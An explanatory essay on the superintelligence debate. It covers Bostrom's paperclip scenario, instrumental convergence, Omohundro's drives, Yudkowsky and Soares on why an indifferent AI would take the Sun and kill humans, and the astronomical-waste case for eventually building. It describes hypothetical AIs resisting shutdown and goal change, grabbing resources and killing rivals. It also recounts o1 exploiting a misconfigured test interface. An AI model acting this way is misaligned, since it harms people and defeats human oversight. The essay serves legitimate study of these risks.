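# Whether to build superintelligence: the fear that it would consume the solar system and the argument that never building it would be a tragedy

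## The scenario, the argument and where they come from

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, and people who have thought about it for decades disagree over whether anybody should. Some argue that a superintelligence indifferent to people would take the Sun's output and dismantle the planets, including Earth, because more energy and matter help with almost any goal. Some argue that never building one would also be a catastrophe, because people would go on dying of causes it could have cured and humanity might forfeit most of its possible future. These claims are compatible, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who came up with the best-known illustration of the danger, believes both.

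That philosopher is Nick Bostrom, who spent many years at Oxford. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at nearly everything, including scientific inventiveness, wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves things that no single person could, but it does not qualify either, because it is not unified enough to count as one mind and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

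Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, such as a program that could take over an accountant's job one month and a chemist's the next. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines clever enough to improve themselves would then spot further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thought in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

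### The indifferent machine

Bostrom wrote about a superintelligence consuming the solar system before he wrote about one making paperclips. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways in which intelligent life from Earth might come to an end, including a badly programmed superintelligence. When people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the questioner in the process. This happens because its designers mistakenly made a subgoal its final goal, not because anyone gave it a hostile one.

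The better-known version appeared a year later, in the 2003 essay. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system and ends up with a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to give it another goal, because it judges every option, including changing its goal, by how well that option serves its current goal, and a successor with different aims would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom used this reasoning mainly to reassure readers that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not want to become anything else. But the reasoning applies only to a machine with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Bostrom doubted that humans have such a goal, and he advised designers to build one into a superintelligence.

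The story rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine could out-think every living physicist and care only about paperclips. It leaves open how likely developers are to produce such a mind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry gives the example of an AI that has to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and might convert all available mass into computer processors to do it. Its final goal is unrelated to the paperclip maker's, but both machines have a use for the same metal and electricity.

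Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, stated the worry in one sentence in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". A slightly different wording ("does not hate you, nor does it love you") circulates more widely, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, starts from it in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Yudkowsky also put the point in economic terms in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, arguing that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a machine that could turn the same atoms into paperclips. Caplan (2016) granted in reply at least that AIs are not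 "automatically nice".

When people quote Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, they usually leave out that he was describing an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things, including copies of itself, atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and people would survive only if it took some account of how the change would affect living things. He did not claim to know exactly how an AI would acquire this machinery, but he argued that designers should assume it would, as an engineer plans for the heaviest load. On his account, an AI that would hurt people if it had unlimited power is wrongly designed, however much power it actually gets. The scenario in his chapter is therefore both a forecast and a stress test, and the stress test still applies even if a reader finds the forecast far-fetched.

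Yudkowsky called the safe alternative "Friendly AI". Such a system is now usually called *aligned*, meaning that its goals are compatible with what its makers and humanity want. A *misaligned* system lacks such goals. An aligned system told to make people happier would do things they would thank it for. The LessWrong Wiki repeats Yudkowsky's example of a misaligned AI that takes smiles as its measure of happiness and reshapes human faces to produce them.

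Misaligned systems could bring about an AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. If AI systems ran every country's army and power stations and no government could switch them off, they would have taken over even if everyone were still alive. Taking the Sun's output would be a further step. It would require a Dyson swarm, which is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. One example would be a cloud of mirrors around the Sun, made from the metal of the planet Mercury.

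### The cost of never building

Bostrom wrote two sentences about paperclips in his 2003 essay and more about what a superintelligence could do for people. With advanced nanotechnology, he said, it could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. It could also stop and reverse ageing, or let people upload themselves by scanning a brain in fine detail and running the same mind on a computer. Despite the paperclip scenario, he closed by advising humanity to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" to minimise the overall risk.

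He reached that advice by comparing the order in which dangerous technologies might arrive. If superintelligence comes first, it may remove the risk that people use nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. In his chapter, Yudkowsky makes nearly the same argument and expresses the same hopes. He also prefers that AI come first, provided that it is Friendly. He thought curing cancer was too small an ambition for such a machine, because the underlying problem is that nobody can program biological cells, and solving it would cure cancer, diabetes and obesity as special cases.

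How much would be lost if superintelligence were never built depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026) distinguishes two standards in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The person-affecting view, as he uses the term, counts only the interests of people who already exist. It would count a fifty-year-old woman who will die of Alzheimer's disease unless somebody finds a cure, but not a child who might be born in the year 3000. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do now, including that child.

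On the impersonal view, the largest thing at stake is the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy in the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It probably includes the other stars of the Milky Way, but it excludes galaxies that recede too fast for any ship to reach. Losing most of it for good would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would qualify even if nobody died early. In 2002 Bostrom used the term "crunches" for disasters of this sort, in which human life continues but its further development is permanently thwarted. The breadth of "existential catastrophe" matters to the dispute because a future without superintelligence, in which people live and die much as they do now, can then count as one, just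 as extinction does. Whether it should count is open to argument, and a reader who holds the person-affecting view will care about that future for quite different reasons.

The year after his book *Superintelligence* (2014) alarmed Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, Bostrom told IBTimes UK that the best possible future would at some point require machine intelligence, and that it would be "a great tragedy if it were never developed". He held this view alongside the book's warnings, and immediately went on to call for work on the control problem, which is how to set up the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion so that the outcome accords with human values. He wanted somebody to solve it before anybody worked out how to build the AI.

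The fear and the hope thus grew up among the same few writers. In 2003 Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and in that work Yudkowsky had set out to describe how to design a benevolent mind, with no suggestion that people should refrain from making one. Bostrom co-edited the volume that carried the sentence about atoms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a paper together on the ethics of AI. One consequence of this common origin is that the danger and the promise rest on the same assumption about power. A machine able to rebuild the human body cell by cell is about as capable as one able to take the planet apart, and anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could do the second should also mark down the first, at least somewhat. (Medicine may need far less than astronomical engineering does, so the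 two need not fall together.)

### Whether, when and under what conditions

People arguing about superintelligence often conflate three questions: whether to build it at all, when to build it, and under what conditions. The conditions might include solving the control problem first or guaranteeing everyone a share of the benefits. Bostrom worried about the sharing of benefits in 2003, because the makers of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves.

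Bostrom has consistently supported building superintelligence, but his answers on timing have differed. In 2003 he said "as soon as possible" and in 2015 "at some point", both times with a condition about safety. In his 2026 paper, he first compares launching immediately with never launching, then considers other dates. He also observes there that Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, still seem to favour building superintelligence after some very long delay. If he reads them correctly, the best-known opponents of building it disagree with him more about when to build it, and how much has to be in place first, than about whether to build it.

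A strict enough condition can settle the other questions. Somebody who would build superintelligence only once it is proven safe, and who thinks it never will be, has in effect answered "never". Conversely, for those who believe somebody is bound to build it, the question becomes when rather than whether. Bostrom held in 2003 that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble at some point anyway. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that a halt works only if everybody joins it, since one defector is enough to undo it. He classed plans that need everybody as unworkable, though he now supports a ban, which would also need everybody.

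The same confusion affects the figure people quote most, the catastrophe probability, or P(doom). This is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, though many people use P(doom) more loosely for any very bad outcome from AI. The figure means little without a date and conditions for the launch. Somebody might give 10% for a launch next year and 2% for a launch after twenty years of safety research, and could then oppose the first and support the second without changing their values.

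By late 2026 these questions were no longer only academic. In September the research organisation RAND published advice to the United States on an uncertain path to superintelligence, recommending that the country spend money now to keep its options open (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he thinks that AI models still lack practical know-how and experimentation rather than intelligence. Wang was responding to a claim made the day before by a mathematician at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. Other mathematicians were still checking the proof, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* continued to list the hypothesis as unsolved. Wang is an interested party,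 and the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Outlook India cites, finds that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control. But Wang also wrote that the path "is not inevitable", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. By early December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a five-part proposal for AI legislation (Zvi, *AI #197*).

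## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would take the Sun and the planets

Bostrom's paperclip story concerns one machine with a strange goal, but Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) covers machines with almost any goal. Omohundro, a machine-learning researcher, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He described several "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. They include improving itself, protecting its goal from modification, protecting itself from harm and acquiring resources.

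Omohundro's standard example, discussed in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot cannot win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, and nothing in its goal counts against killing that person. It would play better with more computing power and with money for chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If somebody else already owns what it needs, it can trade, steal or kill, and it has a reason to choose whichever wins it more games.

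The robot also has a reason to go into space early. Resources are worth more the sooner it gets them, because it can use them for longer and keep others from using them first, and, as Omohundro puts it, "most resources are ultimately in space". He wanted designers to give such machines cooperative goals, and he wanted a system of laws and enforcement to restrain them like the one that restrains human sociopaths, but he did not conclude that nobody should build them.

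### Why enough would not be enough

Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People normally fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. A superintelligence would likewise acquire resources because it had calculated that they would help achieve its goals.

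Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computers to run its own mind. These apply even if it doesn't care about status, which is part of why people accumulate wealth. First, advanced technology gives matter and energy far more uses. A superintelligence could turn them into faster thinking, backup copies, defences or simulated civilisations, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Second, advanced technology makes these resources easier to acquire. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, so a single successful launch could eventually colonise a large part of the observable universe. Expansion would then make sense even if the extra resources were worth very little.

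Even a machine that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to take matter from elsewhere. It could use the matter to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, and then to build more defences around it. Impatience would not necessarily stop it either. A machine that gives less weight to distant gains also gives less weight to the resources it will use in the distant future. If it plans to launch a probe in 100 million years, it discounts the resources the probe will use by about the same factor as those the probe will gain.

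The argument for taking the Sun and the planets then comes down to three premises:

1. The machine has at least one goal that more energy or matter would always serve a little better.
2. It is able to take the Sun's output and the matter of the planets, at a cost lower than what they are worth to it.
3. It gives no weight to whether humans survive.

If all three are true, the machine takes the Sun and the planets, and people die as a side effect.

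Bostrom qualified the second premise. His claim about unlimited expansion concerns a *singleton*, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. A machine that would need many resources to expand into space may do better to use them on something else, and one that starts late may find that its competitors have taken everything within reach. Bostrom said nobody fully understands the strategic considerations that arise when a superintelligence is unsure whether others like it exist. He also warned against relying on good behaviour that is only a means to an end. A machine whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi may cooperate with people while that produces more decimals, and destroy them once that would produce more.

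The first premise has critics too. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain. The strong claim needs extra assumptions, including that the machine would sacrifice anything else to its goal, which is more plausible if the goal is simple. Human behaviour fits the strong claim poorly, since many people reject high-powered careers and some avoid becoming more rational. A reader objected that giving up some rationality for pleasure is consistent with the thesis, just as spending money on a holiday is consistent with earning money in order to spend it. That answers part of the difficulty, but it does not show that a machine would seek unlimited resources. The three still thought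 the model a useful simplification, like supply and demand curves, because designers can use it to explain how their own system differs.

### Why it would not simply leave people alone

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 to answer the many people who accept that a machine might be indifferent to them and conclude that it would ignore them. He gave three reasons why it would not, and he thought any one of them was sufficient.

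The first is that living things contain usable energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he said he had not checked the figure for years. A machine that used this energy to think faster or launch its probes sooner could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

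The common answer is that the asteroids and the Sun hold far more than the biosphere. Soares replied that the machine could take both. If it is truly indifferent, it will also take the biosphere's energy as long as that exceeds the energy needed to extract it. This is valid, but the gain is tiny. On Soares's own figure, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth, an amount the Sun gives off in roughly a thousandth of a second.

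His second reason matters more. If the machine encloses the Sun in a Dyson swarm or takes it apart, Earth freezes unless someone leaves a gap for sunlight to reach it or supplies light by other means. The machine could kill everyone this way even if it had no use for the planet or the people on it. How fast it could do either is an engineering question.

The third reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to threaten the first. The machine could prevent this by watching everybody on Earth closely, even if they tried to evade the surveillance, but Soares thought that killing them would be easier. This gives the machine a motive to act early, possibly long before it has any plans for the Sun, and the motive applies even if it has no use for anything in space. The argument assumes, though, that guarding people would take up enough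 of the machine's resources to matter to it.

### The price of leaving Earth in sunlight

Many effective accelerationists (e/accs), who want AI development to go faster, believe the solar system is big enough to share. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) answers them by working out what a superintelligence would give up if it shared.

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². The fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives is the second area divided by the first, which simplifies to *R*²/4*d*². Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so:

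(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky's figure, which he got from OpenAI's o1 model, is 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the small difference comes from rounding. He then applied the fraction to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he put at $170 billion. The result is $77.18, which Arnault could easily afford to send to a stranger but does not.

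Yudkowsky said the comparison makes a narrow point. He was not accusing Arnault of meanness, and he agreed that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one. Whether Arnault spends the money depends far more on what he wants than on how rich he is. Random generosity would not help either. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to whatever came into his head, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that. A machine that leaves a hole in its Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth has slightly less energy for everything else it wants to do, so it has a reason to leave the hole only if it cares about something on Earth.

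He added that a superintelligence that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. If the Sun's whole output were Arnault's fortune, those 800 gigawatts would be worth less than a tenth of a cent. If the superintelligence did not care about people, the size of the solar system would not make them any safer.

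### Why trade is no guarantee

If the machine will not give people sunlight, perhaps they could buy it. Economists have a famous result that seems to promise this. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

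| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But it can spend 8 hours making 30 extra buns and trade them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, which would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hotdogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20 hours to make. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

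The law only compares trading with leaving the other country alone. It assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their land, and leaves out what Freedonia could gain by taking it. If Freedonians could move into Sylvania and work there as fast as they do at home, they would make almost 58 hotdogs and 58 buns in the 50 hours that the Sylvanians need to make 30 of each. That gain is much larger than the one hour saved through trade, and only scruples or what it would lose in a war would hold Freedonia back.

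Yudkowsky's historical examples are the Europeans who took land from Native Americans and the horses that went to the glue factory after cars arrived. A horse could still do useful work, but that work was sometimes worth less than its hay. People would be in the same position with $77 worth of sunlight. To keep it by trading, they would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. He thought it would be odd if they could. In the same way, Arnault may want a cookie and even get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, but he will not pay $77 for it if he can get it for less elsewhere.

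Soares made the same point about matter. Humans do not yet know how to take cows apart and build something better, which is why they have not done it, and he expected the number of cows to fall if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply. The remaining horses are alive largely because some people like them. A machine that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment, would do that instead of trading with the person.

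Humans might still have something worth buying, if they knew something, or were something, that a superintelligence could not easily copy. But economic theory does not guarantee them a place, because the argument from comparative advantage holds only while taking a trading partner's resources is impossible or not worthwhile.

### The easygoing machine

One could also deny the first premise. Somebody could try to build a superintelligence that uses a few gigawatts, does its job and has no further goals. In decision theory, such an agent is called a *satisficer*. It stops searching when it finds an outcome that is good enough, whereas a *maximiser* always prefers the outcome that scores highest.

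Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that companies would not stop at building an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some start-up would carry on. Similarly, many people stop working once they have a million dollars, but some, like Elon Musk, do not. An easygoing AI would protect people only if every other AI were easygoing too. Yudkowsky saw no way to achieve that through ordinary commercial development, so he supported a worldwide ban.

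Yudkowsky also argued that training selects for persistence. He cited an incident from OpenAI's safety documentation for o1. Testers gave an early version of the model a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a program on another machine and read a secret string of text, but a fault in the test setup kept the target from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface for the system running the exercise, and tried to find out why the target had failed. When it could not repair the target, it used the interface to start a fresh copy with a command that printed the secret text. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. In Yudkowsky's view, this training produces habits such as noticing errors and trying another route, and those habits got the model around the broken exercise.

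He compared this with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without anything like human passion. A programmer could write a version that gives up a pawn or two when it is certain to win, but that version would be more complicated, because a general search for winning moves already produces tenacity. The comparison supports the claim that capable systems tend to be persistent at their tasks. To support the first premise, the o1 incident would also have to show a system gathering resources beyond what its task required, and it does not.

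Giving a superintelligence a modest goal may not limit the resources it takes, either. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent, it will keep checking and keep acquiring more resources to do so. This agent is still a maximiser, though, because it tries to make the probability of success as high as possible, whereas a true satisficer would stop at, say, 99%.

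Yudkowsky replies that a true satisficer might not stay one, because building a maximiser is one way to get a good enough result. A very lazy person who could make tireless servants might find that making them took the least effort, and a lazy AI might likewise build a successor that is not lazy, or rewrite its own code. But a satisficer accepts any plan that clears its threshold, including many less drastic ones, and the argument doesn't establish how often it would pick the dangerous one. It does show that making an AI a satisficer gives no lasting protection unless the design also prevents it from building or becoming a maximiser.

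His last argument is about what training is likely to produce, since developers do not write a modern AI system's goals by hand. If training leaves a machine with a hundred different goals, most of them may be easy to satisfy, but he thought it likely that at least one would concern the world at large and could always be served slightly better by spending a little more energy. One such goal is enough to make a Dyson swarm worth building. He also distrusted the example of a clever friend with no ambition to rule the universe, because the friend has never had the chance to rule it.

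### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer

Yudkowsky and Soares made these arguments for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its thesis, as Lawfare quotes it, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The thesis is limited to techniques like today's, so it allows for a later method that works. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the claim that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default as the book's "one easy call".

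In the book's ninth chapter, a superintelligence uses the oceans as coolant until they boil, repurposes stars and builds minds the size of stars. One way to repurpose a star is to draw out its hydrogen and fuse it in a reactor, which captures energy that the star would waste. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call each of these technologies speculative. They find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits by some means. They say that exactly how close does not matter, but that the consequences would very likely reach beyond Earth.

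Their conclusion can hold even if the second premise is quite doubtful. A machine that never enclosed the Sun could still kill everyone to prevent a rival, if it were powerful enough to win. The first premise has to be true of only one part of the machine's goals.

The third premise is much harder to establish because, by Yudkowsky's arithmetic, sparing Earth would mean giving up only one part in 2.2 billion. A machine that placed even a very small value on human survival might do that, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected under Soares's post. Soares replied that getting a machine to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. The book's case for this rests largely on how little developers know about what they are making. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports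 that Yudkowsky and Soares liken the process to alchemy.

According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether humanity would die out. A machine that valued people very slightly could take almost all of the Sun's output and still let sunlight reach Earth.

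## The case that never building superintelligence would forfeit the long future

Extra energy and matter would be useful to people for the same reason they would be useful to a paperclip maker. Long lives, cities and concert halls all take energy, and nearly all the energy humanity could ever reach is being released by stars that nobody lives near. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated what humanity loses by leaving those stars unused. The impersonal argument against never building superintelligence grew out of that estimate, although the paper is about settling space and says little about AI.

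### Lives lost per second

Bostrom asked how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. By one existing estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives are lost for every century of delay in settling it. That estimate assumed people could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. He wanted a lower bound, so he made two more cautious estimates.

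The larger estimate assumes that people live as computer simulations. He thought others had made a strong case that the resources of a single star could run a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating a person's surroundings adds little, so one star could support about 10²⁵ simulated minds. The smaller estimate assumes ten billion biological people around an average star.

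| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |

The last two rows assume a life lasts about a century. The bottom row is the number of lives lost per century divided by 3.16 billion, the number of seconds in a century. For simulated people, Bostrom gives 10²⁹ lives per second, about three times what his assumptions produce, apparently because he rounded up. His figure for biological people, "over 10¹³", is correct. The two columns differ by a factor of a million billion, and his argument only requires the numbers to be huge, so the error doesn't affect it.

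Other assumptions matter more. One is that the lives would be worth living, which he thought likely because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably also give its members decent conditions. Another is that nobody else will have settled the stars first. A third, needed only for the larger estimate, is that simulated people would have experiences.

The argument also requires that delay cause a permanent loss. It does, but only because stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody is there to use it, so a later start leaves less. If the whole history of space settlement could instead start and end one second later, just as many people would get to live.

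Utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total wellbeing, have the most obvious reason to care about such figures, but Bostrom argued that many other people should accept them too. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as happiness will reach the same result, provided they think that more good lives are better than fewer and that a good life counts equally whenever it happens. He thought even these conditions could be relaxed somewhat. A person who values variety, and so cares less about each additional civilisation, would still see an enormous loss if a significant part of what they value doesn't diminish in this way.

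### Why the same numbers favour caution

By these figures, bringing space settlement forward by a single second would make room for more lives than any charity could hope to save. Bostrom nevertheless argued against prioritizing speed, because settlement might never happen. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. A small change in the chance of ever settling space is therefore worth far more than a small change in the date.

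He put the exchange rate at more than 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of existential risk. He didn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a settled universe would stay valuable for *T* years. A delay of *D* years loses the fraction *D*/*T* of that value, and an extra probability *p* of failure loses the fraction *p*. The two losses are equal when *D* = *pT*. With *T* at one billion years and *p* at 1%:

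0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

A longer future makes the figure larger, hence his "over". He told utilitarians to simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!".

In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argued that the expansion of the universe is no reason to rush. Whole galaxies pass out of reach every year, but they amount to only about one part in five billion of the resources humanity could reach. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. A ship leaving now, even at close to the speed of light, could only ever reach places within about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year per year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. That is about three or four galaxies a year out of some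 20 billion.

At Ord's rate, humanity would have to wait 50 million years to lose 1% of the galaxies. A more realistic wait is the twenty years in the earlier example, in which safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Waiting that long would raise the chance of getting the whole future by eight percentage points and lose four billionths of the galaxies, so the gain would be 20 million times the loss.

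The paper's name has helped to obscure this conclusion. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the term, writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, for instance because an asteroid kills everyone. Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late, which he found much less important.

### Two conditions on cheap delay

The loss from delay is this small only if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance each year of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, and a safe superintelligence would end those dangers. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk, an expected loss equal to that from 50 million years of Ord's receding galaxies. Under these assumptions, a ten-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a superintelligence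 catastrophe by more than one percentage point. The other risks people run while waiting therefore matter far more than the receding galaxies. The same consideration led Bostrom to want superintelligence before nanotechnology.

The exchange rate also depends on humanity lasting a very long time once it is past the danger. A simple model that Ord proposed in 2020 shows how much. Let every century that humanity survives be worth *v*, and let every century carry the same probability *r* of ending everything. The expected value of the future is then:

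*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk afterwards, would raise the sum to *v*/*r*. That is an increase of *v*, one century's worth of value, whatever *r* is. If the risk is 1% per century, removing one percentage point of risk now is therefore worth 100 years rather than 10 million.

The astronomical figures are therefore right only if the risk falls close to zero at some point and stays there. There are reasons to expect that. If people lived around a thousand stars, a disaster on one planet would not kill them all, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might protect them from one another. But this is still a prediction, and the star counts are not evidence for it.

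### When a delay becomes a catastrophe

A permanent halt could be a catastrophe even if each year of delay loses almost nothing. After a thousand-year halt, people could still gain nearly everything that superintelligence would make possible, but if nobody can ever lift the halt, they will be limited to what they can achieve without it.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots how valuable humanity's existence is at each moment and takes the area under the curve as the value of the whole future. The area grows if humanity lasts longer or if its existence becomes more valuable. Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years, but people who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long. A humanity that never left Earth would miss at least 99.9% of its possible lifetime. The loss would be far greater if a larger population also makes a civilisation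 more valuable, which Ord treats as an open question, because the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets.

Bostrom's broad notion of existential catastrophe includes this stagnant future. He told the interviewer Adam Ford in 2025 that forever failing to develop superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe, a stronger statement than his remark ten years earlier that it would be "a great tragedy".

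A permanent halt would not be as bad as everybody dying, even though the term "existential catastrophe" covers both. On Ord's measure, a billion years of good lives on Earth is worth about ten million times as much as one more good century followed by extinction. The two share a term because both look like almost nothing beside a settled galaxy.

People who put great weight on the distant future do not necessarily want to hurry towards it. *For A Deep Reflection* discusses Ord's proposal for a Long Reflection, in which humanity, once it is safe, would take its time to work out what it wants before making choices it cannot undo. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people could avoid both extinction and AI takeover and still end up with a future far short of the best possible one. On the impersonal view, then, a halt should be one that people can end when they are ready.

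### Soares on a future without superintelligence

Soares warns about superintelligence, but he also thinks that giving it up for good would be a terrible mistake. He explained why in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), an essay that his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a short draft and their conversations. In it, Soares calls himself a transhumanist and says he wrote the essay partly so that readers would not think he opposed superintelligence. He hopes for a future full of strange new minds, some made of silicon, and thinks such machines could be people.

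The essay ranks four possible owners of the reachable universe. Humans helped by a friendly superintelligence would do best, and humans without one would do much worse. A randomly chosen alien species would do worse still, and a misaligned AI would do worst of all because it would probably leave nothing that anybody could value. Soares thinks a superintelligence would help people for the same reason that intelligence has helped them so far. A human can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, and working out what a good future looks like may require holding millions.

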